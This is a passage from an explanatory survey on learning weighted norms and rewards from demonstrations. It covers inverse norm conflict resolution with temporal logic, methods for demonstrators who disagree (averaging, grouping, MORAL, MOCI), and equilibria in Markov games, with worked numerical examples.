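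Kasenberg and colleagues are right about storing the whole history, but their reply also counts in part against their own method. Someone has to supply the proposition "the patient has withdrawn consent", and a designer who thinks to include it already suspects that consent matters. They concede that propositions have to be supplied, and note that IRL usually needs a list of features as well. The advantage of the logic is therefore one of degree, since the designer still has to foresee which events matter, but not how they combine over time.

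Kasenberg and colleagues also tried to infer norms from an agent that had none. The demonstrator maximised random rewards in a grid of 16 cells, and a program searched for formulas that described its behaviour. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed the inferred formula earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. The researchers count this as a success for prediction, and compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The result also means that a formula that fits well does not show that the demonstrator follows a norm.

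### What it costs to break a norm

To infer weights from behaviour, the observer needs an account of how an agent with given weights behaves. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* provides one, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms. The robot should keep the rooms clean at all times (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), keep humans from being injured (40,000), and not talk to people while they are speaking (5).

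The first norm is already impossible to obey, because a human keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. Every policy has zero probability of keeping the rooms clean for ever, so an instruction to maximise that probability gives no guidance. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot leave time steps out of account, at a price. The violation cost of a course of events τ is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the norm φ:

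$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{J \,:\, \tau\setminus J \,\models\, \varphi}\; \sum_{t\in J}\gamma^t$$

Here J is the set of deleted steps, and τ∖J ⊨ φ means that what is left satisfies φ. If a puddle takes three steps to dry and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting for it to dry breaks the cleaning norm at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The total cost is the weighted sum over all the norms,

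$$\mathrm{Viol}_{w}(\tau) = w_1\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_1}(\tau) + \cdots + w_N\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_N}(\tau)$$

and the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. Vacuuming up the puddle would damage it once, at a cost of 200, so it waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans that up. Broken glass is different, because it doesn't evaporate and injures the human on entering the room, which happens with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.

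To find such policies, the planner has to keep track of the history that matters to each norm. A standard procedure turns any formula into an automaton, a small machine with its own states, which it changes according to the propositions that are true at each step. The automaton for the care norm does little more than remember the last signal. The planner then builds a product, a larger Markov decision process in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of every automaton. The present state of the product contains all the history that the norms need, so the best policy there requires no further memory. To ignore a norm for one step, the agent leaves that norm's automaton where it was and pays the weight. If x is a state of the product and s the state of the environment within it, the cost of taking action a and behaving as well as possible afterwards is

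$$\mathrm{Viol}_w(x,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{u}\Big[\sum_{i} w_i u_i + \gamma \min_{a'}\mathrm{Viol}_w(x',a')\Big]$$

where uᵢ is 1 if the agent ignores norm i at this step and 0 if it doesn't, and x′ is the product state that results. This is the usual equation for the value of an action, with costs in place of rewards and an extra choice of which norms to ignore. Repeated substitution solves it. (States from which the agent could never satisfy the norms, however many steps it ignored, simply get the maximum cost.)

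### From behaviour back to weights

Inverse norm conflict resolution runs this calculation backwards. The observer knows the environment, the norms and some recorded behaviour, and infers the weights. The weights can't be negative, and they are scaled to add up to one, because multiplying them all by the same positive number wouldn't change what the agent does.

The algorithm first summarises the recordings as an observed policy. In each product state that the demonstrator visited, this policy gives equal probability to every action the demonstrator took there at least once and zero probability to all others. For each candidate set of weights, the algorithm then computes π_w, the noisily rational policy that those weights would produce. The choice rule is the same as before, with −Viol_w(x,a) in place of the value Q(s,a).

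The mismatch between the two policies in state x is their relative entropy,

$$C_w(x) = \sum_a \pi_o(x,a)\,\log\frac{\pi_o(x,a)}{\pi_w(x,a)}$$

where π_o is the observed policy. It is zero when the policies agree and grows without limit as π_w gives less and less probability to something the demonstrator did. The best weights are those that minimise the expected discounted sum of these mismatches for an agent that follows the observed policy. The algorithm finds them by gradient descent, changing the weights in small steps in the direction that reduces the sum. (The gradient is approximate, because it ignores how the weights alter the planned behaviour itself, but Kasenberg and Scheutz found that it works well in practice.)

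Suppose that, in the puddle example, the observer considers only the norms about cleaning and damage, and sees the robot wait every time. The penalty is 2.97w₁ for waiting and w₂ for vacuuming. Let β be 1/150, the value Kasenberg and Scheutz used in their experiment (they write it as 150 and multiply). Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 make the penalty for waiting larger than the penalty for vacuuming, and the mismatch is 28.7. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 make the penalties almost equal, so the model waits 75% of the time and the mismatch falls to 0.28. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the mismatch is less than a trillionth. The robot's true weights, 1 and 200, become 0.005 and 0.995 when scaled to add up to one, and they fit only negligibly better. The observer learns that w₂ is more than about three times w₁ and almost nothing else.

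All of this evidence comes from an action never taken, vacuuming the puddle, in a state that the robot did visit. In states that the robot never visited, the observed policy allows every action equally, and the algorithm sets the mismatch to zero. (The paper's wording is ambiguous, but setting the mismatch to zero in the visited states would leave nothing to minimise.) Unvisited states still affect the calculation indirectly, because the cost of an action depends on where it might lead. But the observer draws no conclusion from what the robot didn't do in them. Inferring a prohibition from the fact that the robot never went there takes a different method.

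The observed policy records whether the demonstrator took an action but not how often, so a single mistake can greatly change the inferred weights. If the robot waits nine times and vacuums once, the algorithm treats both actions as equally acceptable, as if the robot had done them equally often. The best fit then gives them equal penalties, with w₂ at 2.97 times w₁. Recordings from two people who rank the norms differently would have the same effect.

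### Four ways through a grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is good, and the cell between them is bad. The first norm, with weight w₁, is to always be in the good cell, and the second, with weight w₂, is to never be in the bad cell. The agent can't satisfy the first norm because it starts outside the good cell, and the quickest way there breaks the second. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

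If moves never failed, the direct route would take two moves and the route through the centre would take four. The detour adds two steps outside the good cell but avoids one step in the bad cell, so it would be worth taking once w₂ was more than about twice w₁. In the actual grid, with slips and discounting, the threshold for w₂/w₁ is about 1.82. The agent can also slip sideways from the centre into the bad cell, so above a ratio of about 9.5 it goes round by the right-hand side instead. In the good cell, one move in 15 slips downwards, so an agent that tries to stay there spends roughly one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one. Above a ratio of about 14, it ignores the good cell and only tries to avoid the bad one.

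For each of these four regimes, Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one set of weights and generated ten runs of ten steps. They gave the algorithm four candidate norms, the two real ones and two decoys ("never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell").

| Ratio w₂/w₁ | Behaviour | Actual w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂ | Decoys: never good, always bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Straight up, through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
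| 1.82 to 9.5 | Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases the recovered weights fall in the right regime, and an agent that uses them behaves exactly like the demonstrator, even in cells where the observer never saw the demonstrator act. The weights can still be far from the true ones. In the first case the demonstrator weighted the two violations equally, but under the recovered weights, missing the good cell is twice as bad as being in the bad one.

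The demonstrations couldn't have identified the exact weights, because all the weights within a regime lead to the same behaviour. Ignoring the decoys, any w₁ between about 0.095 and 0.355 sends the agent through the centre, so a demonstrator with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 behaves the same as one with 0.324 and 0.676. The recovered weights are closest to the truth in the third case, where the regime is narrowest, with w₁ between 0.067 and 0.095. The cat that never made a mistake was uninformative for the same reason. A demonstrator that chose noisily would reveal more about its weights through how often it took each route, but this algorithm discards the frequencies.

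In the last case, the algorithm gave no weight to the norm of being in the good cell and some weight to the decoy norm of never being there, and the resulting policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their model of the demonstrator's choices was too noisy, and they report that a more exact one gives better results but takes longer to converge. The demonstrator's behavior may also be poor evidence about the good cell, because an agent determined to stay out of the bad cell has to stay away from the good cell next to it, and so acts much like an agent that dislikes both. Every step violates exactly one of the real norm and the decoy, so equal weights on the two cancel out. The algorithm's weights therefore amount to an aversion of 0.066 to a cell that the demonstrator valued at 0.06.

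The grid doesn't test the main reason for using temporal logic. Both norms apply to one step at a time, so a plain reward function, with a penalty of w₁ for each step outside the good cell and w₂ for each step in the bad one, would produce the same behaviour. A more informative experiment would use conflicting norms that depend on past events, such as a duty of care that depends on consent and conflicts with another duty.

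### Why the observer needs to see conflicts

An agent that obeys all its norms incurs no violation penalty, so its behaviour is optimal under every set of weights. Watching a robot clean dry floors without damage for a year therefore doesn't reveal whether it gives more weight to cleanliness or to its own safety. Similarly, most of what people do satisfies both "be on time" and "keep off the grass", and only the occasions when they can't do both show which norm they prioritise.

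One conflict gives one inequality, and varying the conflict gives more. If the robot also waits for a puddle that takes ten steps to dry, at a penalty of 9.56w₁, the lower limit on the ratio rises from 2.97 to 9.56. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a puddle that never dries carries a penalty of only 100w₁, so no puddle could distinguish a ratio of 150 from one of 200. A gamble could distinguish them if, for example, vacuuming had only a one-in-ten chance of causing damage. Its expected penalty would then be 0.1w₂, and the robot would wait as long as the penalty for dirt stayed below 15w₁ at a ratio of 150, or below 20w₁ at a ratio of 200. Amin and Singh's observer used similar gambles to measure rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a related idea for future work, in which an agent invents moral dilemmas and puts them to a person to learn how that person ranks norms.

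### Limits of the method

The observer has to supply the candidate norms. If the demonstrator follows a norm that isn't on the list, the algorithm will fit its behaviour using only the weights of the listed norms. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), an earlier paper by Kasenberg and Scheutz, addresses how to find a norm by inferring a single formula from behaviour. Their program starts from random formulas and improves them by a process modelled on evolution, favouring formulas that are short and that the demonstrator satisfies much better than random behaviour would.

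In one test, the demonstrator was trying to stay in a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the program scored formulas by what happened, most of its 20 runs produced only a formula that nothing can satisfy, but all 20 runs found the right one when it scored them by the actions the demonstrator chose. In the other test, a vacuum robot was following the rule "vacuum at the next step until the room is clean". The program never recovered this rule and instead found "the room is always clean", which is shorter and leads to the same behaviour. The search took about nine hours for a world of 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could have represented the goal in both tests, and that IRL would probably have found it faster. They haven't yet combined the two methods to learn several norms together with their weights.

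Running time is also a problem when the norms are known. The product contains a copy of the environment for every combination of automaton states, and at every step the agent chooses which norms to ignore. With four norms it has 16 choices, and with 20 it has over a million. Because running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method impractical for real systems.

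A more basic assumption is that a violation is bad in proportion to how long it lasts. They doubt this is true of real moral norms but think the approach could accommodate other measures. The weights can make a moment of injury count for more than a week of dust, but a broken leg and a scratch count equally if they violate the same norm for the same length of time.

Discounting makes this worse, as another of the vacuum robot's scenarios shows. Broken glass is on the floor again, but the robot can now warn the human, who may be on the phone. The planner has the robot interrupt the call and then leave the glass there for ever. The interruption carries an expected penalty of about 4, and never having a clean room again carries one of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Together these are still less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty for permanent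 dirt would be 200, and cleaning would be the better choice. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factor would therefore misread such a choice as evidence about the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) later made the weights easier to compute in a related setting, where they belong to a temporal logic formula and are learned from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. The method simplifies the formula and takes logarithms, which turns products of unknown weights into sums. It then finds the weights by mixed-integer linear programming, a standard type of optimisation, while preserving safety guarantees. The paper applies the method to robot navigation and to data from Formula 1 races.

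*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) adds the operators for "obligatory" and "permitted" that Kasenberg found missing. Its model learns a hidden traffic norm from drivers who always obey it, together with one rule written by an expert. The written rule helps the model evaluate about 81 of 384 possible situations that never occur in the demonstrations. In this logic, something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move. If a situation had no permitted moves, everything would be obligatory, so the model requires at least one permitted move in every situation. This requirement keeps the logic consistent, but a driver whose every move breaks some rule would also need a ranking of the rules.

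### Norms with exceptions

People often settle a conflict between norms by treating one as an exception to the other. Drivers, for example, stay on the road except to get round an obstacle. *Symplex* (2025), by Deane and Ray, describes a system that learns norms of this kind without being given a list of candidate norms. It starts with recordings of an expert and a model of the environment with no constraints. A neural network learns by trial and error how to reach the goal. The system then looks for an action that the network rates highest but the expert never took, and marks it as invalid. A second program, which learns logical rules from examples, generalises from the marked actions to a rule such as "a move that ends off the road is invalid". The system retrains the network with a penalty for breaking the rule subtracted from the reward, then repeats the process.

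In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned to stay on the road and to enter junctions only on a green light. Deane and Ray then gave it recordings from a larger map with a pothole in the road. Leaving the road carried a penalty but was not forbidden outright, so the system could add a rule against driving into the pothole and learn to go round it by briefly leaving the road. An absolute ban would have left the car stuck. A person can also step in while the system is forming a rule, for example by rejecting "stay on the road" as too simple and telling the system to consider the pothole.

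Symplex needs a vocabulary that includes terms such as "on the road" and "before the pothole", but it doesn't need complete candidate norms. It also ranks norms more crudely than inverse norm conflict resolution does. It gives newly learned rules larger penalties than old ones, so the order of learning decides which norm prevails. That gives the right answer for the pothole, but if the system had learned about potholes before roads, it would favour staying on the road. The three-page paper reports no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often this matters. In a follow-up, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deane and Ray put weights on the constraints themselves to handle social norms that might conflict.

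## Demonstrators who disagree: averaging, grouping or trading off

In a long corridor, half the people always pass oncoming walkers on the left and the other half always pass on the right. Suppose a left-passer gets a reward of 2 for passing on the left, 0 for passing on the right and −5 for walking straight into the other person. A right-passer's rewards are the same with the sides swapped. (The outcome also depends on which side the other person picks, which makes this a game, but we ignore that until the next section.) The average of the two rewards is 1 for either side and −5 for a collision. This average reflects everyone's wish to avoid collisions, but it gives passing on the left and passing on the right the same reward, although each person prefers one of them.

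An observer who pools the recordings and fits one reward function has the same problem as with the park's mixed visitors. The fitted reward is the same for both sides, so it predicts that each walker picks a side at random every time. Such a walker would keep to one side for ten encounters in a row only about once in 500 tries, but everybody in the corridor does it.

Averaging demonstrators' rewards can favour an action that none of them prefers. Suppose one walker prefers to step one metre to the left of centre and another one metre to the right, and each walker's reward falls with the square of the distance from the preferred line. The two rewards are −(x + 1)² and −(x − 1)², where x is the position in metres from centre. Their average is −x² − 1, which is highest at x = 0, where the two walkers collide.

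### One reward for everybody

Averaging makes more sense when the demonstrators want nearly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Demonstrator i has the weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* is the common standard and ηᵢ is noise drawn independently for each demonstrator. They justify the assumption of a common standard by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. In his view, people share a set of moral rules but apply them imperfectly, just as competent speakers make grammatical mistakes.

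Write μ(π) for the discounted total of each feature that a policy π can expect. Its value by the common standard is then w*·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature totals have the same value, whatever w* is. Some IRL algorithms, including maximum entropy IRL, look for a policy whose feature totals match the average of the recordings. Such a policy does about as well as the average teacher, meaning a policy that picks one teacher at random and imitates that teacher throughout. The theorem says how much data this takes. With d features, each between −1 and 1, and a w* of length at most 1, the policy comes within ε of the average teacher's value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of teachers n and the length of each recording L satisfy

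$$n \ge \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L \ge \log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt{d}}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}$$

and if the algorithm matches the recorded features to within ε/3. For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that means about 266,000 teachers and 44 steps from each. (No policy could earn more than about 32 in this setting, so an error of 1 is fairly small.) Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the number may be large, but point to an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that drew on data from 1.3 million people.

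So far the argument hasn't used like-mindedness at all. It would hold for any collection of teachers, including the two halves of the corridor. Like-mindedness matters for whether the average teacher is worth matching. Let μ* be the feature totals of the best policy by the common standard and μᵢ those of teacher i. The teacher's loss by that standard is

$$w^*\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i) = w_i\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i) - \eta_i\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i) \le -\eta_i\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i)$$

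The inequality holds because teacher i's policy is the best policy under teacher i's own weights, so the first term on the right can't be positive. A teacher with little noise therefore loses little. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a bound on the average loss that grows in proportion to the number of features, and they give an example in which the loss grows that fast. Adding teachers doesn't remove the loss, because the new teachers are as noisy as the old ones.

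In the worst case, no algorithm can use the data to do better than the average teacher. Suppose a canteen offers three dishes, scored for taste and healthiness: stew (1, 1), chips (2, −1) and salad (−1, 2). If the common standard weights both features at 1, stew is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. But a diner whose noise adds enough weight to taste takes the chips, and one whose noise adds enough weight to health takes the salad. With a standard deviation of 1 in each weight, only about a third of diners choose stew. In an example of this kind, Noothigattu and colleagues adjust the scores until the shares are exactly equal. They then add two more features, so that a different common standard makes another dish the best while the shares stay the same. Even infinitely many diners couldn't show which standard was the true one, so for any algorithm there is a standard under which it does no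 better than the average teacher.

When the features do determine the best option, an observer who knows the distribution of the noise can sometimes find it. For problems with a single state, like the canteen, Noothigattu and colleagues search for weights that would produce the observed share of teachers choosing each option. They simulated 500 teachers choosing among three options and varied the scores to change how many picked the best one. Their algorithm always found the best option over a wide range in which taking the most popular option always failed. This range included cases where hardly any teacher had chosen the best option.

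That is impressive if the diners share a standard and apply it badly. But if the people who take chips want chips, the algorithm recommends a compromise that most of them don't want. The corridor also fits the formal assumption, with a common standard that is indifferent between the sides and noise that pushes each walker one way or the other. The theorem then correctly guarantees that picking a side at random is as good as any other choice, judged by a standard that nobody holds. The observer supplies the assumption about whether differences between people count as error.

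### A reward for each group

The alternative is to sort the demonstrations into groups and fit a reward to each. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this for demonstrations that aren't labelled with who made them or why. The same driver might be going safely to the shops one day and rushing to a meeting the next. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case which group each demonstration belongs to.

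The observer picks a number of groups K and starts with random reward weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ for each group j. The expectation step computes the probability that recording ξᵢ came from group j, given the current rewards:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)}$$

where π_θ is the noisily rational policy for weights θ. The maximisation step then updates the groups. Each share becomes the average of the probabilities zᵢⱼ over all the recordings, and each group's reward weights become those that make the recordings most probable, with recording i counting in proportion to zᵢⱼ. This second part is ordinary IRL on weighted data. The two steps alternate until the groups settle.

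In the corridor, take K = 2 and three recorded encounters per walker. Suppose the initial rewards imply that group 1 passes on the left 60% of the time and group 2 does so 40% of the time. A walker who went left three times then belongs to group 1 with probability 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. After the maximisation step, group 1 passes on the left 77% of the time. The next round raises this to 97% and the one after that to more than 99.99%, so the method finds the two conventions without any labels.

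With only one encounter per walker, the method would not have separated the groups. A walker who went left once would belong to group 1 with probability 0.6, the maximisation step would leave that group's estimated rate of going left at 60%, and further iterations would not change the estimates. Two groups with firm, opposite conventions produce the same single encounters as one crowd with no preference. Grouping depends on seeing the same demonstrator make several choices with the same intention.

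Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles, using five recordings from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. With K set to 5, the method produced two distinct policies and three copies. It divided recordings that fitted both experts between groups, as it should. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four styles of driver, such as one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and one who hit every car but stayed on the road. Using the resulting groups to interpret a new recording in one of these styles worked much better than pooling all the data, and better than learning from the new recording alone.

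To act for a new person, the method averages the groups' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the person belongs to that group. For a stranger in the corridor, this average is again equal for both sides, but a few encounters are enough to make it higher for one.

The puddle test suggests that having too many groups does little harm, at least if someone notices the copies in the results. Having too few is worse, because at least one group must combine people who want different things. With K = 1, the method again infers the indifferent reward. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid fixing the number of groups by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea to neural networks.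 All the groups share one network that turns the state into features, and each group has its own smaller network that turns those features into rewards.

These methods become computationally demanding when states and actions are continuous, according to Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) likewise describes most methods for several intentions as limited to discrete states, and cites a study that used 17 discrete features to group students by learning behaviour. Mone and colleagues reverse the usual order. They train a network to place similar recordings close together, divide the recordings into clusters without fixing how many, and then run IRL on each cluster. In their experiments, this gave better clusters and rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL,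 a neural method that needs the number of groups in advance.

Their approach makes it easier to see whether an error came from the grouping or from the reward learning, but similar behaviour doesn't always mean a similar goal. Two people heading for the same exit from opposite ends of a building move in opposite directions, so grouping by behaviour can separate them. Mone and colleagues accept this kind of split, since they count different strategies for the same task as different modes of behaviour. The woman in the park who dislikes grass and the one who obeys a ban take the same path, so no way of grouping recordings can separate them until something in the park changes.

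### Separate rewards and a chosen trade-off

Even after learning both groups' rewards, a robot in the corridor still has to pass people on one side or the other. In *MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning), Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn a reward from each demonstrator and then ask somebody how to combine them. Unlike the grouping methods, MORAL requires each recording to be labelled with its demonstrator.

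The first stage is adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One controls an imitator with policy π. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the imitator's. It contains a function f(s,a) and gives the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The imitator receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so it does well by taking steps that look like the demonstrator's. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the imitator's steps from the demonstrator's, D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π. The cat's stay-put reward had the same form, and it is one of many rewards that fit the behaviour. For this purpose the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even when several rewards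 are mixed. But Peschl and colleagues found that agents trained afresh on the learned rewards performed worse, which suggests that the rewards depended on the situations the imitator had met in training.

The second stage learns the weights w for combining the rewards. MORAL starts with a uniform distribution over non-negative weights (of length at most 1) and trains an agent on the average mixture. From time to time it shows a judge two recordings of the agent's behaviour, τ₁ and τ₂, and asks which is better. The judge's answers are assumed to be noisy in the usual way:

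$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}}{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}+e^{w\cdot r(\tau_2)}}$$

where r(τ) lists the total that a recording earns under each demonstrator's reward. Bayes' rule then updates the distribution over weights. Suppose there are only two candidates, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the judge prefers a recording that earns (4, 1) to one that earns (1, 4). The first candidate gives this answer a probability of 0.86 and the second gives it 0.14. If the two started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 86%, and the agent trains on the new average weights, 0.71 and 0.29. MORAL picks questions for which either answer would rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities.

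Peschl and colleagues tried this in two simulated worlds. In the emergency task, an agent has 75 steps in a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward pays the agent for each step at the extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations show another agent saving people. The simulated judge always ranked saving more people higher and used the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions to the judge, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. After 1,000 questions, an agent trained with a standard method that learns a reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The comparison favours MORAL because it also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward. The task has only one demonstrator, so the conflict is between a norm and the agent's job rather than between demonstrators.

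The two demonstrators in the delivery task disagree about whether to help people or clean dirty tiles, but both avoid stepping on vases. The agent has 50 steps in a 16-by-16 grid and a hand-written reward for delivering packages. Peschl and colleagues varied the ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning that the judge wanted, using every combination of 1, 2 and 3. With 25 questions per run, most of the resulting agents came close to the requested ratio. Agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward has no penalty for breaking them.

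In another test, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and had the judge prefer whichever recording broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both demonstrators' rewards penalise breaking vases, and the weights can't be negative, so no mixture favours it. The judge therefore can't override what the demonstrators agree on, which protects against a malicious judge but also stops a well-meaning one from correcting a shared bad habit. Peschl and colleagues note that the protection holds only if every demonstrator's reward leads to safe behaviour.

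All the judges were simulated, and the method is sensitive to their mistakes. When 10% of the answers were random, the agents' behaviour was noticeably further from the requested ratios. But even with 30% random answers, the method did slightly better with well-chosen questions than it did with randomly chosen questions and perfect answers.

### Shared limits and individual preferences

MORAL keeps what the demonstrators share only because it appears in every reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) models the shared part separately. Its method, MOCI, assumes that all demonstrators face the same hard constraints, a set of states that nobody may enter, and that each type of demonstrator has its own weights over a common list of features. For example, drivers share speed limits and lane boundaries, but some prefer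 a short route and others a scenic one.

MOCI groups unlabelled recordings by expectation-maximisation, much as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do, and adds a search for constraints to each round. It can forbid only states that no demonstrator visited. Forbidding one rules out every alternative route through it, which makes the routes the demonstrators took more probable. MOCI repeatedly forbids the state that most raises the probability of all the recordings, and stops when the gain falls below a threshold. It needs the threshold because forbidding an unvisited state never makes the recordings less probable.

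The test world was a small grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten recordings came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it did the same for some ordinary tiles that neither walker had reason to visit. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator.

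Shah and colleagues' own check suggests that the improvement did not come from modelling the disagreement. They ran MOCI on 50 sets of mixed recordings, once with two types and once with only one.

| Average over 50 runs | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of forbidden states found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of marked states that were truly forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
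| Log-likelihood per recording | −203.73 | −203.70 |

The differences in the first three rows are small compared with the variation between runs. Shah and colleagues report that the gain in likelihood is statistically significant, but it makes each recording only about 3% more probable. Even with one type, the error is about a tenth of the earlier methods' errors, so most of the advantage must come from something other than having several types, perhaps from learning the reward along with the constraints. In this world, at least, an observer can learn what everybody avoids without working out what each demonstrator wants. MOCI also needs the number of types in advance, and it cannot represent a rule that people occasionally break.

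### Where the weights come from

Enough varied demonstrations can show that people fall into groups, what each group prefers and which things nobody does, but not how much one group's preferences should count against another's. When a single agent's norms conflict, its choices reveal their relative weight. We can't observe such a choice between groups, because someone who passes on the left in the corridor never has to choose between her own convention and somebody else's.

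Adding up the rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because behaviour doesn't determine their scale. Suppose the walkers now make mistakes, and each kind keeps to its own side 88% of the time. The choice rule divides every value by β, so a higher β means more careless choices. A right-passer who gets 2 for the right-hand side with β = 1 behaves this way, and so does one who gets 20 with β = 10, because 2/1 = 20/10, so the recordings are the same in both cases. But if we add the reward of one left-passer, who gets 2 for the left-hand side, the sides tie in the first case and the right-hand side wins by 18 in the second.

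Every method therefore has to set the scale by convention. Adversarial IRL treats all demonstrators as equally noisy, so a careful demonstrator gets larger rewards than a careless one whose preferences are just as strong. Peschl and colleagues then divide each reward by the total that its imitator earns, mainly to stop a single answer from ruling out too many weights. That total depends on an arbitrary zero point. If an imitator earns 10 over 50 steps, adding 1 to the reward for every step leaves its behaviour unchanged but raises the total to about 60, so its preferences count for a sixth as much. Weighting groups by their size is another convention, and the sizes depend on whom the observer happened to record.

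The judge's answers supply information that the demonstrations lack, and they can correct for a bad choice of scale. Peschl and colleagues say that a single expert has to decide which trade-off the agent should aim for, and that technical methods alone can't settle which values it should have. If several people answer, the problem of disagreement returns. In the example with two candidate weights, a second judge who gives the opposite answer to the same question returns both candidates to 50%, and the agent goes back to training on equal weights. With equal weights, it has no preference between left and right in the corridor.

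## Two players with opposed rewards: what their equilibrium reveals

When a left-passer meets a right-passer in the corridor, only one of them can pass safely on her preferred side. If both keep left, the left-passer gets 2 and the right-passer gets 0. If either of them switched sides alone, they would collide and both get −5, so neither has a reason to change. An observer who only sees them keep left can't tell that one of them would rather keep right.

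A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players who act at the same time. The transitions and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. A player's reward may cover anything she cares about, including how the other players fare. The players' policies form an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, if no player can gain by changing only her own policy.

A player's reward function is hard for an observer to infer from her policy because it has an entry for every combination of the players' actions, while her policy covers only her own. If two players have five actions each, each player has 25 unknown rewards in every state. Her policy in that state gives the observer four independent numbers, since the five probabilities sum to one. Games with a single state and a single move are enough to show what information about the rewards is lost.

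### Stakes and dilemmas that an exact equilibrium hides

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins k from the other player if the coins match and loses k if they don't. If either player favoured one side, the other could exploit it, so in equilibrium both show heads half the time. Against an opponent who plays evenly, the matcher's average reward is 0.5k − 0.5k = 0 whichever side she shows, for every k. Even play therefore fits small stakes, large stakes, and k = 0, where neither player cares about the result. It also fits a negative k, where the "matcher" wants the coins to differ, so an observer can't tell from even play which player wants them to match.

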